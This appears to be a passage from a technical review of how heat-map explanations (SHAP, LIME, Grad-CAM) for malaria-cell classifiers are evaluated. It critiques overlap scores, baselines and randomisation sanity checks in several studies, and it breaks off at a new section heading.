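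The network correctly labelled the first displayed cell as uninfected and the second as infected, but it labelled the third, an infected cell, as uninfected. On the third cell, SHAP concentrated on the upper right of the image, LIME marked several separate regions, and Grad-CAM highlighted the lower part of the cell. Kunwar and Dangol infer "a lack of coherent internal reasoning" and suggest that diverging maps could be used to flag cells for manual review.

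Kunwar and Dangol's first cell casts doubt on this inference. SHAP produced a diffuse speckle with no main region, while Grad-CAM picked out a small area of different colour. They describe these maps as well aligned, but they set no rule for agreement before looking. The maps could just as easily count as divergent, and Kunwar and Dangol might have called them that if the network had been wrong.

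Several ordinary causes could also produce the scattered maps of the third cell:

- The network's answer was "uninfected", a class with no particular object to highlight. If Kunwar and Dangol explained the predicted class, the methods could scatter on a correct "uninfected" answer too.
- The final prediction averages the network's outputs for several altered copies of the image. If the maps explain only the original copy, they explain a different calculation from the one that produced the error. A separate map for each copy would reveal this.
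- LIME's random sample or SHAP's background images may have shifted the bright regions, which repeated runs would reveal.
- Grad-CAM's grid on ResNet-18 is only 8 by 8 for the 256-pixel images in their main experiment, so one active square can colour a large part of the cell.
- The crop may contain no visible parasite. Kunwar and Dangol used the original labels, some of which are wrong, and a tight outline can cut a parasite off. An expert could check this without any map.

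Any of these causes could apply even if the network processed this cell in the same way as the others. For example, a rule that compares the total dark purple area in every cell with a fixed threshold would miss a pale parasite.

Three cells are too few to link divergence with error. If the maps had diverged on just one of the three by chance, it would have been the misclassified cell a third of the time. To be a useful warning sign, divergence must also be rare on correctly classified cells. Suppose maps diverge on 80 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of correct predictions. Among the 5,237 test cells, 107 of them misclassified, this would flag about 86 errors and 1,026 correct cells, so a reviewer would find about one error in every 13 flagged cells. The network's own probability needs no extra computation and might work better, but Kunwar and Dangol don't compare the two.

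### How good examples mislead

Good-looking examples are easy to find even when most maps miss the parasite. If only 30 per cent of a network's maps land on it, a researcher who looks at 20 random maps has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least three that do, which is enough for a figure. *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* (2026) also presents "representative examples" of its Grad-CAM and LIME maps, but whether they are representative depends on how they were picked, which a reader can't tell from the pictures.

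Showing only correctly classified cells leaves out the most useful examples, such as an uninfected cell that the network classifies as infected because of a stain deposit.

Large parasites are a subtler problem. A round parasite at least half as wide as the cell covers the cell's centre wherever it lies, so a map that is always brightest in the middle would hit it every time. A typical ring is a fifth as wide as the cell and would cover the centre only about once in 16 cells if rings were equally likely to lie anywhere inside. A small ring near the edge is therefore a much better example than a schizont, although it looks less striking.

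Readers can get the conclusion from a caption before they have looked at the image. Islam, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Transformer-Based Deep Learning Model for the Detection of Malaria Parasites*, deserve credit for choosing their displayed test images at random and noting that no parasite masks existed for measurement. But they describe the red areas of the heat maps as the lesions themselves. Without separate marks showing where the parasite is, a reader tends to look for it where the map is red, and any darker patch there can seem to confirm the match.

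A heat map can also look far more decisive than measurements of it justify. Apurba and colleagues measured the share of their maps' total brightness that fell inside the box drawn around each cell. It exceeded chance by only 0.0485, although with many cells this difference was highly statistically significant. The box surrounds the whole cell, so even a large excess would not have shown that the maps highlighted the parasite.

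### A blind reading of a random sample

Reading maps by eye is still useful because a person can recognise a platelet or a badly cut crop that nobody thought to annotate. The following procedure guards against the problems above.

1. Before anyone looks at a test map, fix the network, map method, layer, class score and threshold. Use validation cells to set a minimum strength below which a map counts as blank.
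2. Sort the cells of the test patients into four groups: infected cells called infected, infected cells called uninfected, uninfected cells called uninfected and uninfected cells called infected. Have a script draw 60 at random from each group, or take the whole group if it is smaller, and limit the number from any one patient where possible.
3. Give a microscopist the photographs without maps or labels. The microscopist marks every parasite, other stained object and piece of a neighbouring cell, or records that no parasite is visible.
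4. Give a second reader each photograph with an outline around the map's strongest region. This reader doesn't know the label, the prediction or which network produced the map, and chooses from a fixed list: parasite, other stained object, cell edge, plain cytoplasm, outside the cell, or no clear region. The outline has no colours for positive and negative values, since those would give away the prediction.
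5. Mix in an equal number of swapped maps, in which the outline comes from another cell in the same group.
6. Have another reader repeat part of the work, and publish the counts for each group together with all the sampled images.

The swapped maps show how often a match occurs by chance. If the second reader places 80 per cent of the real outlines on a parasite and 55 per cent of the swapped ones, much of the apparent success comes from large or central parasites. Only the 25-point difference suggests that the maps change with the parasite's position from cell to cell.

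A sample of sixty cells has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way, and more if many of the cells come from the same few patients. Sixty cells are enough to distinguish a network whose maps usually land on the parasite from one whose maps rarely do, but not to rank two similar networks. Kunwar and Dangol could have come close to filling all four groups, since their printed table has 71 uninfected cells called infected and 51 infected cells called uninfected. At half a minute per image, the second reader would need about four hours for 240 real and 240 swapped maps.

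The groups need separate counts because a good result looks different in each. For infected cells called infected, the outline should usually be on the parasite. For uninfected cells called infected, it is useful to list the objects inside the outlines, which may be mostly platelets, stain deposits or neighbouring cells. For infected cells called uninfected, the microscopist's marks are the first thing to check, because they show whether the crop contains a visible parasite. For uninfected cells called uninfected, blank maps are acceptable, but outlines that repeatedly follow the edge of the crop would be a reason to test whether the edge influences the network.

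### Named features in place of a heat map

Issah, Delahunt and Mukamakuza (2026), in *SGMCE*, object that a heat map can't show whether a bright region is a chromatin dot or a staining artefact, or give a reason for choosing one species over another. Their system describes each detected parasite in words, such as "double chromatin dot" or "amoeboid cytoplasm". A microscopist can look at the photograph and disagree with such a description, which is harder to do with a heat map.

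The system works on thick smears. A detector first outlines each parasite and assigns it one of four species. Software then cuts out the outlined area and measures 14 features of its shape, colour, chromatin and pigment. Circularity, for example, is 4πA/P², where A is the area and P the perimeter, and equals 1 for a perfect circle. To find chromatin, the software uses a colour scale a* that runs from green to red. It looks for pixels redder than the rest of the parasite:

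a*_i > μ + max(1.2σ, 8),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a* inside the outline. A connected group of such pixels counts as a chromatin dot if it covers between 0.5 and 15 per cent of the parasite's area.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, then receives two pictures of the parasite, the 14 measurements, the detector's species label and a summary of the World Health Organization's descriptions of each species. It writes an explanation that supports the label and gives reasons for excluding the other species.

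Issah and colleagues automatically scored the explanations for 737 detections in 139 images. Of these detections, 528 were parasites and the rest were white blood cells. The parasite explanations averaged 0.91 for mentioning the expected features of the species, 0.99 for mentioning its most distinctive features, and 0.97 for agreement between the text and the measurements. No microscopist checked the explanations.

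These scores don't show which features the detector used. The system never accesses the detector's weights, and GPT-4o receives the species label before it writes. If the label is wrong, the instructions still lead it to justify that label. The agreement score has a similar weakness, because it compares the text with measurements that were in GPT-4o's prompt. When the prompt contains "Chromatin dots: 2 (DOUBLE", GPT-4o may mention two dots simply by copying the prompt.

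The text and the measurements can also agree when both are wrong. Explanations for 174 of the 233 *P. falciparum* detections mentioned dark pigment, and the software had recorded pigment in all of them. Yet most *P. falciparum* parasites in a blood sample are usually young rings, which seldom contain the pigment haemozoin. The software counts any sufficiently dark group of pixels as pigment, so it may have counted dense chromatin. Stain deposits pose the same problem that Issah and colleagues raise against heat maps. If the detector mistakes a deposit for a parasite, the system measures the deposit and records a reddish speck of the right size as a chromatin dot.

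The scores for expected features are also too high. The distinctive features of *P. falciparum* include the crescent-shaped gametocyte, which a ring-stage parasite doesn't have. The list has at most five distinctive features, so the average score of 0.96 for this species means that at least 80 per cent of its explanations got credit for the crescent. But only 10 of the 233 explanations described the parasite with a word such as "elongated", "banana" or "crescent". Other explanations may have used synonyms, but an explanation can probably score well merely by resembling a description of the species.

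*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) tests whether each of the same 14 features differs between *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax* crops, using a stricter significance threshold of 0.0036 to allow for 14 tests. This is a sensible check because a feature that doesn't differ between the species can't help to distinguish them, but the detector may still ignore a feature that does differ.

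To find out whether the detector uses a named feature, a researcher has to change that feature in the image. They could paint over one of two chromatin dots, leave the rest of the image unchanged and run the detector again. If this lowers the *P. falciparum* score more than painting over an equally large patch of cytoplasm does, the detector probably uses the second dot. A simple way to test GPT-4o's explanations is to give it the wrong species label. If the explanations are just as fluent and score just as well, they reflect the label more than the parasite.

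## Measuring how well a map overlaps the parasite

An overlap score replaces a reader's judgement of a heat map with a number, and software can compute it for every infected test cell instead of a sample of sixty. The calculation needs an outline of the parasite, a formula for comparing the map with the outline and, for some formulas, a threshold that turns the map into a region. These choices can affect the score as much as the network does. For example, the score can be low because of the threshold used. The way someone cropped the picture can also produce a high score.

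### Three scores

Let A be the set of pixels inside an expert's outline of the parasite, and M the set of pixels left after a threshold removes the fainter parts of the map. Intersection over union is

IoU = |M ∩ A| / |M ∪ A|,

the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the map keeps 100 pixels, the parasite covers 60 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. Some papers report the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. For the same map it is 80/160, or 0.50. Dice is never lower than IoU, so anyone comparing two papers should check which score each one uses.

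IoU falls if the map misses part of the parasite or spills beyond it. It is misleading when the threshold, rather than the map, determines the region's size. It also penalises a map that covers only one of two parasites in a cell, although one is enough to make the cell infected.

The share of attribution inside the outline needs no threshold. If m_i is the map's value at pixel *i*, with negative values set to zero,

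share = Σ_(i in A) m_i / Σ_i m_i.

Faint attribution across the background can lower this score a lot. Suppose the parasite covers 4 per cent of the crop and has a value of 1 throughout, while every other pixel has a value of 0.05. The map looks nearly perfect, but only 45 per cent of its attribution is inside the outline. A large parasite can instead inflate the score. If it fills two thirds of the crop, a map with the same value everywhere puts 67 per cent of its attribution inside the outline. The score is therefore informative only when compared with the parasite's share of the crop's area.

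The simplest score is the percentage of cells in which the map's highest value falls inside the parasite's outline. Haze and thresholds don't affect it. But it uses only the peak, so a map that peaks on the parasite counts as a hit even if it has an almost equally bright spot on a platelet. Large parasites are also easier to hit by chance. On a 14 by 14 grid, the peak can locate a typical ring but not the chromatin dot within it.

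### Drawing the outline

The NIH cell images have no parasite outlines. According to Wilm and colleagues, 165 of the full smear photographs have contours and the other 800 have centre points, but both mark whole cells. Measuring overlap with the parasite therefore requires outlining it first.

In *Optimized CNN framework for malaria detection using Otsu thresholding−based image segmentation*, Singh, Prabha and Abdulla (2025) drew polygons around the visible parasites in 100 images from another collection. They reviewed each polygon twice and compared doubtful cases with published examples. They mention no microscopist, which is a weakness. Having two microscopists outline the same cells separately would be safer. The IoU between their outlines gives a realistic target, since we shouldn't expect a map to match an expert better than a second expert does.

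Both experts need to follow the same rule on whether the outline of a ring-shaped parasite includes its clear centre. If the ring's band is a sixth as thick as the whole ring is wide, the centre takes up 44 per cent of the disc. A map that covers the disc exactly then scores only 0.56 against an outline of the band alone. Including the centre is the better rule for Grad-CAM, because its grid is too coarse to show the centre separately.

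Many datasets mark parasites with boxes instead of outlines, because a box takes only two clicks to draw. A round parasite fills 79 per cent of the box around it, so a map that matches the parasite perfectly scores 0.79 against the box. A crescent-shaped gametocyte lying diagonally fills much less of its box, so a map can score higher by covering the empty corners than by covering the parasite.

### The effect of parasite size

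A common threshold rule keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the brightest 25 per cent. The region then has the same size whether the parasite is large or small, which limits the score. If the map keeps a share *m* of the crop and the parasite covers a share *a*, the highest possible IoU is

min(a, m) / max(a, m).

A map that picks its pixels at random overlaps the parasite in about *ma* of the crop, so its IoU is about

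ma / (m + a − ma).

The table gives both values for *m* = 0.25, assuming a crop that just fits a red cell 7.5 micrometres across and a box drawn around the parasite.

| Parasite | Share of crop | Perfectly placed map | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, a fifth of the cell's width | 4% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Ring, 2.4 micrometres wide | 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Parasite half as wide as the cell | 25% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
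| Schizont filling two thirds of the cell | 67% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Box that fills the crop | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An IoU of 0.38 is therefore nearly perfect for the ring in the second row and poor for the parasite in the third. Estimates of a ring's size also differ enough to change the highest possible IoU. The CDC's figure of a fifth of the cell's width is 1.5 micrometres, while *Content aware multi-focus image fusion for high-magnification blood film microscopy* gives 2 to 3 micrometres. Between 2 and 3 micrometres, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.28 to 0.64. The average IoU over a test set depends partly on which parasite stages the patients had.

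A pass mark makes this worse. If a map has to reach an IoU of 0.50 while keeping 25 per cent of the pixels, it can pass only when the parasite covers between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the crop. A young ring covers less than that, so even the best possible map of it fails.

The simplest remedy is to keep as many pixels as the outline contains. The highest possible score is then 1 for every parasite, and the score depends only on the share *h* of kept pixels that fall inside the outline: IoU = h / (2 − h). Using the outline this way is fair as long as it only sets the size of the region and isn't used to compute the map. However, the score no longer shows whether the map was too spread out, so the share of attribution should be reported with it.

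The map's grid also limits the overlap. If an unsmoothed map marks every grid square that a 45-pixel ring touches, its IoU with the ring is at most 0.69 on a 14 by 14 grid and 0.39 on a 7 by 7 grid. Smoothing can raise or lower the IoU, but one network may still rank above another on overlap only because their grids differ.

### Baselines without a network

A score needs to be compared with the scores of maps that contain no information about what the network learned. Random pixels are the easiest of these to beat and the least useful, because real maps form compact spots. A square patch that covers a quarter of the crop, placed at random entirely within it, averages about 0.41 against a centred parasite of the same size and shape, while random pixels score 0.14. If a network's maps score 0.40 and its paper compares them only with random pixels, readers won't see that a randomly placed patch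 does just as well.

A fixed spot in the middle of every crop is a harder baseline to beat. It can score very well when the software cuts each crop around a detected parasite, because the parasite is then near the centre. The swapped maps used in a blind reading serve the same purpose, and they also reproduce any other patterns the maps share.

For stained parasites, the hardest baseline to beat may be a simple brightness threshold. Otsu's method, from 1979, converts a photograph to grey and finds the brightness level that best separates dark pixels from light ones. Singh and colleagues compared its output with their 100 hand-drawn masks and got an average IoU of 0.738 (a Dice coefficient of 0.848). The method needs no training and no knowledge of malaria, and it would also divide a healthy cell or a stain deposit into dark and light. If a network's maps score about 0.74 on the same images,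 they overlap the parasite no better than the dark pixels Otsu's method picks out.

Some displays hide any attribution that falls outside the detected parasites. *MalariAI* (2026) describes a system that detects parasites in a full smear and then classifies them, with an overlay that draws the heat map only inside the boxes around detected parasites. It recommends the overlay to clinicians as a "spatial audit trail". A clinician can use it to see whether the map falls on a stain deposit inside a box, but any score computed from it would count all the attribution as inside the boxes, whatever the network had learned. Measuring overlap therefore requires the complete map.

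### The TRACE-Mal pilot

The pilot study *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, November 2026) reports overlap in unusual detail. Its prototype, TRACE-Mal, detects parasites in thick smears and sorts them into *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax*. The team cut 2,847 crops from 250 images in the public Lacuna Malaria Datasets, which include a box around each parasite. Of these crops, 1,624 showed *P. falciparum*, 489 *P. vivax* and 268 white blood cells. Another 412 contained no parasite, and 54 were for experiments on mixed infections.

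Bitew and colleagues classified each crop with six networks and averaged their outputs. The combined classifier recognised 86 per cent of *P. falciparum* parasites and 74 per cent of *P. vivax*. For every crop, they computed a Grad-CAM, a LIME and a SHAP map and kept the brightest 25 per cent of pixels in each. They counted a method as supporting the prediction if this region had an IoU of at least 0.50 with the annotated box.

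Grad-CAM's average IoU with the box was 0.79 for *P. falciparum* and 0.73 for *P. vivax*. The maps from different methods overlapped less with one another, with an IoU of 0.63 between Grad-CAM and LIME, 0.57 between Grad-CAM and SHAP, and 0.54 between LIME and SHAP. These three values average 0.58, which means that two regions of equal size would share about 73 per cent of their pixels.

Accuracy rose with the number of supporting methods:

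| Supporting methods | Crops | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Three | 712 | 89.5% |

Accuracy rose less consistently with the number of supporting methods than the table suggests. When LIME and SHAP supported the prediction and Grad-CAM did not, accuracy was only 78.8 per cent, below the figure for a single method. Overall, accuracy was 86.2 per cent when two or more methods supported the prediction and 78.9 per cent when one or none did.

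A network's own probability already gives some warning of errors, so Bitew and colleagues tested whether the number of supporting methods adds anything. They used the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.812 with the probability alone to 0.836 with both, a gain of 0.024 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.008 to 0.041), or 24 more correctly ordered pairs per thousand.

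The researchers fixed their thresholds before testing, tried other thresholds afterwards and reported baselines, which is more than most malaria papers do. They also point out that the IoU depends on the size of the box and that 100 altered copies per crop is a small number for LIME. But the numbers have other problems that the researchers don't mention.

### Figures that do not fit together

The accuracy table covers all 2,847 crops. The networks trained on 1,708 of these, and the researchers used another 456 for tuning, so only the remaining 683 crops, from 60 images, test how well the pattern holds on unfamiliar data. Bitew and colleagues split the data by image but don't mention splitting it by patient. The detector trained on 200 of the 250 images, which must have included at least 10 of the 60 test images.

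They do report a separate analysis of the 60 test images, but its results are hard to accept. The gap is again 7.3 points, and the gap and confidence interval for each species are identical to those for all crops (6.2 points, from 1.9 to 10.5, for *P. falciparum*, and 8.4, from 2.1 to 14.8, for *P. vivax*). The test images contain a quarter of the crops, so their intervals should be about twice as wide, and the same figures can hardly be correct for both sets.

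The overall interval on the test images, 2.9 to 11.8 points, also looks too narrow. If the 683 crops had the same proportions and accuracies as the full set, the margin would be at least 6 points either way, and the lower end would be close to zero. The trend test statistic, adjusted for crops from the same image, is 27.0. This is the statistic for all 2,847 crops, 38.6, divided by 1.43, so it isn't held-out evidence either.

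A map can't overlap a parasite that isn't there, so under the stated rule all 412 parasite-free crops belong in the row with no supporting method. That row has only 251 crops, so at least 161 parasite-free crops must have counted as supported by one or more methods, under a rule that the study doesn't describe. The 73.8 per cent is therefore not simply the accuracy on parasites that all three maps missed.

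Bitew and colleagues report an IoU of 0.76 for Grad-CAM overall and 0.25 for a random baseline, but the baseline doesn't fit their stated rule of keeping a quarter of the pixels. Under that rule, random pixels reach 0.25 only if the box fills the whole crop, and then no map could score above 0.25. For Grad-CAM to average 0.76, most boxes must cover about a quarter of the crop, where random pixels would score about 0.14. The researchers may have built the baseline differently, for example from smooth blobs. They may also have reported the share of the box that random pixels cover, which is 0.25 for a box of any size. In that case, the mistake slightly understates Grad-CAM's lead over random pixels.

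Their centre baseline of 0.41 is also puzzling. A disc over the middle quarter of the crop would score 0.83 against a centred square box of the same area, so many boxes must lie well away from the centre. That is odd, because software cut these crops out around parasites.

Grad-CAM's average score of 0.79 for *P. falciparum* is the same as a perfect tracing of a round parasite would get against its box. That is remarkably high for coarse maps from several networks, and the score would be worth recomputing from the code that accompanies the study.

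Thin smears have produced even higher overlaps. Bitew and colleagues cite values of 0.85 and 0.82 from *Interpretable deep ensemble model for species-level malaria detection from thin blood smears* (Belay, Seid and colleagues, *BMC Medical Imaging*, 2026), but warn that the numbers are not directly comparable because the data, annotations and threshold rules differ.

The size effect shows how serious that warning is. To score 0.85 against a box that covers 4 per cent of a crop, a map's region must cover between 3.4 and 4.7 per cent. In DenseNet-121, one of the networks in Belay and colleagues' ensemble, a single square of the final grid covers 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image. A score of 0.85 is believable for large parasites or for an annotation that surrounds more than the parasite, but for young rings it would need exceptionally sharp maps and a strict threshold.

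### Agreement between methods as a warning sign

Kunwar and Dangol suggested flagging a cell for manual review when its maps diverge, but they had only three cells. TRACE-Mal's accuracy table doesn't test the suggestion either, because it counts how many maps overlap the annotated box, not whether the maps agree with each other. Two maps that highlight the same stain deposit outside the box agree perfectly, but neither is counted.

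The count also can't serve as a warning in a clinic, because someone must already have marked the parasite. A clinic could substitute the box from the system's own detector, but the detector may be wrong on the crops that need review. Bitew and colleagues computed the IoU between pairs of maps, which needs no box. They would flag one example prediction, whose three maps had an average pairwise IoU of 0.29. However, they don't report accuracy separately for predictions with low and high pairwise IoU, so the proposal to flag diverging maps remains untested.

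Even with the boxes available, the warning is weak. Flagging every crop with fewer than two supporting methods would send 863 of the 2,847 crops (30 per cent) to a reviewer. These would include about 182 of the 456 errors (40 per cent) and 28 per cent of the correct predictions. About one in five flagged crops would be misclassified, compared with about one in six crops picked at random.

Box size may explain part of the pattern. Under any of the methods, a prediction cannot count as supported if its box covers less than 12.5 or more than 50 per cent of the crop. If boxes of unusual size also tend to contain hard-to-classify parasites, such as very small rings, supported predictions will be more accurate even if the maps contain no information about the network's reasoning. Bitew and colleagues tried other thresholds, and the gap stayed between 5.6 and 8.9 points, but every fixed share of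 pixels favours some box size. Comparing supported and unsupported crops with boxes of similar size would test this explanation.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because LIME's map varies from run to run. Bitew and colleagues didn't measure how much it varies, and without that measurement an IoU of 0.54 between LIME and SHAP is hard to interpret. Two LIME maps of the same image might overlap only slightly more.

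Measured agreement of 0.58 is still more useful than an impression. *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* describes Grad-CAM and LIME as consistent because both were seen to highlight relevant regions on correctly classified samples. However, two methods can both seem to highlight the right area while a quarter of their pixels differ. The paper also counts "staining patterns" among the relevant regions, and it would be concerning if both methods highlighted the stain.

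A proper test would compute pairwise IoU between maps on held-out patients, without using the annotations, and check whether low values predict errors that the network's probability does not predict. It should include correctly classified parasite-free crops, where maps may be scattered without indicating an error.

### Location and feature

High overlap shows that the attribution lies on the parasite, but it doesn't show which of the parasite's features the network responds to. *CT-Malaria Detection via Adaptive-Weighted Deep Learning Models* reports that Grad-CAM was bright over chromatin dots and ring forms, and concludes from this that its networks relied on regions specific to the parasite. But a network that responds to any small dark object would produce the same maps on the same infected cells.

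False alarms can distinguish the two explanations. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* deals with the parasite that causes Chagas disease. When the classifier correctly identified an infected image, Grad-CAM highlighted compact, high-contrast structures that fitted the parasite's nucleus and its kinetoplast, a smaller body of DNA. In false alarms, it also highlighted compact dark structures. Some of these turned out to be parasites that the annotators had missed, but others were the nuclei of white blood cells. An overlap score computed only on correctly classified infected images would have been high, without revealing that the classifier confused these nuclei with parasites.

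In TRACE-Mal, as in Alawfi's study, overlap is little help in explaining why the classifier chose one species over another. All three methods supported the prediction on 712 crops, but the classifier was still wrong on about 75 of them. All 14 of the features that Bitew and colleagues adapted from Issah and colleagues differed between the species, but researchers would have to change the image to find out which ones the classifier used. They do this when they calculate insertion and deletion scores, adding or removing highlighted pixels and recording the classifier's output.

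Low overlap is also ambiguous. It may come from a small parasite and a generous threshold, or from a network that uses genuine signs of infection elsewhere in the blood. *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears* describes networks trained on thin-smear images without visible parasites. Some images came from people whose infection only a sensitive genetic test (qPCR) could detect, and others from people who tested negative. The best network was right 62.0 per cent of the time, which the paper attributes to slight changes in the red cells. If this is right, some of the evidence for malaria lies outside any outline a microscopist would draw. But a signal this weak can't account for 95 per cent accuracy on the NIH cell images, so maps that regularly miss a visible parasite there still need an explanation.

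## Testing whether a map reflects the model

In most infected crops, the parasite is the darkest and most sharply outlined object inside the cell. A map that highlights anything conspicuous will therefore highlight the parasite and get a good overlap score, even if the network has learned nothing, because the score compares the map only with an expert's outline, not with the network.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the model's output depends on. A faithful map can look wrong to a microscopist. If a network relies on a stain deposit, for example, its map should highlight the deposit. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that a heat map can also overlap a lesion just because of the image's structure, without showing the evidence the network used.

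Researchers can test a map's faithfulness by changing the network and checking whether the map changes. They can also change the image where the map is bright and check whether the network's output changes.

### Replacing the trained weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed its maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the images, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the method isn't showing what the trained network learned.

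"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first randomises a trained network's weights from the output layer down towards the input, adding one more layer each time and comparing the new map with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An analyst who displays only absolute values would miss that change.

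Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends on how one measures the change in its maps. On the largest network, Adebayo and colleagues also used structural similarity, a score that compares two images patch by patch. By that score, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided maps did. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which resemble each other more than detailed maps do.

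A small example from the same paper explains how an untrained network can outline a parasite. The network has a single 3 by 3 filter *w*, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The derivative of its output at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l),

where *k* and *l* run from −1 to 1, and *a* is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In evenly coloured cytoplasm, the nine values of *a* are all the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same derivative. At the rim of a parasite, some are 1 and others 0, so the derivative changes and the rim shows up in the map. This happens with random values of *w* too.

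### Disputes over the test

Later experiments partly confirmed the result. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responds to randomised weights. Guided backpropagation is not one of these methods, because it modifies the gradients.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images confounds the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method works.

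To avoid this, they built tasks in which the correct map and the untrained network's map should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. It also passed when they placed two everyday photographs side by side and only one of them determined the label. They judged a small number of maps by eye, but this is enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights.

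In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise how the test scores maps. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if either map is random static. A method that produces only static would get an excellent score, because its maps never resemble each other.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only partly when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to an empty part of the image, that part stays irrelevant even when the layers above are randomised. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet, a signal can also bypass the randomised layer. When they randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the map stayed largely the same. The class scores before and after randomising single layers were also correlated, so the network had changed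 less than the test assumes.

Guided backpropagation did much better in a test that covers parts of the image in the order given by the map. The network's output fell faster with its maps than with those from gradient saliency or integrated gradients. This result is compatible with the original criticism. Networks often rely on conspicuous objects, so a method that outlines them will often pick out pixels that affect the output without using much information from the network. An edge detector might do well for the same reason.

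### Randomising a malaria classifier

Single-cell crops resemble the handwritten digits that Yona and Greenfeld were concerned about. An infected crop usually contains one parasite and little else to highlight, so a guided map centred on the parasite is weak evidence of what the model has learned. This is true whether the method ignores the weights or the trained and untrained networks both respond to the only object available. The guided saliency maps in the 2018 National Library of Medicine study therefore add little to its Grad-CAM maps and occlusion test.

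Researchers can easily run the randomisation test on their own classifier. They make a copy with random weights, compute maps of the same test cells for both networks, and measure how often each network's maps highlight the parasite. The difference between the two scores is more informative than the trained network's score alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same kind of test to detectors, so the test would also suit systems that search full smear photographs.

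Testing Grad-CAM requires more than one randomised copy of the model. Suppose a researcher randomises only the final classifier, and most of the feature maps below it peak on the parasite. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at the parasite will be positive in about half of the copies. Grad-CAM would show a bright spot on the parasite in those copies and nothing in the others. Averaging the results from ten or more copies gives a fairer test.

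A version of the two-object task would be a harder test. A researcher could combine an infected cell and a cell carrying a platelet in one picture, then train one network to detect parasites and another to detect platelets, both on pictures that contain either, both or neither. On pictures with both, the two networks' maps should highlight different objects. A method that highlights both objects for both networks isn't suitable for checking what a malaria classifier has learned.

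Developers may also change a network after training. Kunwar and Dangol pruned 30 per cent of their network's weights to make it faster, and its accuracy rose from 97.90 to 98.11 per cent. They cite earlier work in which removing many weights distorted Grad-CAM maps, but they report no comparison of their own network's maps before and after pruning. A clinic using the pruned network would need new maps.

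### Deletion and insertion

The other kind of test leaves the network unchanged and alters the image. In a deletion test, software removes patches from the image in order of their value in the map, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. In an insertion test, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

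*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) writes the deletion score as the area under the resulting curve:

deletion = ∫₀¹ p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the class probability after removing a fraction θ of the image. A low deletion area and a high insertion area are good.

Suppose a crop has only four patches: a chromatin dot, the loop of cytoplasm attached to it, plain cytoplasm and the cell's edge. Map A ranks them in that order and map B in reverse. The network's predicted probability of infection might change as follows.

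| Patches removed or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Area | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Map A does better on both tests, but the two tests can disagree. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods which did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This can happen in a cell with two rings if either is enough for the network to call the cell infected. A map that ranks one ring first and the other last scores well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the second ring keeps the deletion curve high until the end.

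Comparing different networks by these areas can also mislead, because a network that stays confident on damaged images will have large areas in both tests, even if its maps are no better or worse. *MaxGRNet*, a study of eye-disease classifiers, reports an insertion area of 0.705 for ResNet50 and 0.661 for its own network. ResNet50 also had the higher deletion area, 0.611 against 0.528, so it did better on insertion and worse on deletion.

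*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* adjusts for this. It subtracts the deletion area from the probability on the original image, and subtracts the probability on the blurred image from the insertion area. It also reports how many of the first restored pixels lie outside the retina. The same count would be useful for malaria crops, where patches outside the cell shouldn't rank highly.

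### Images unlike the training images

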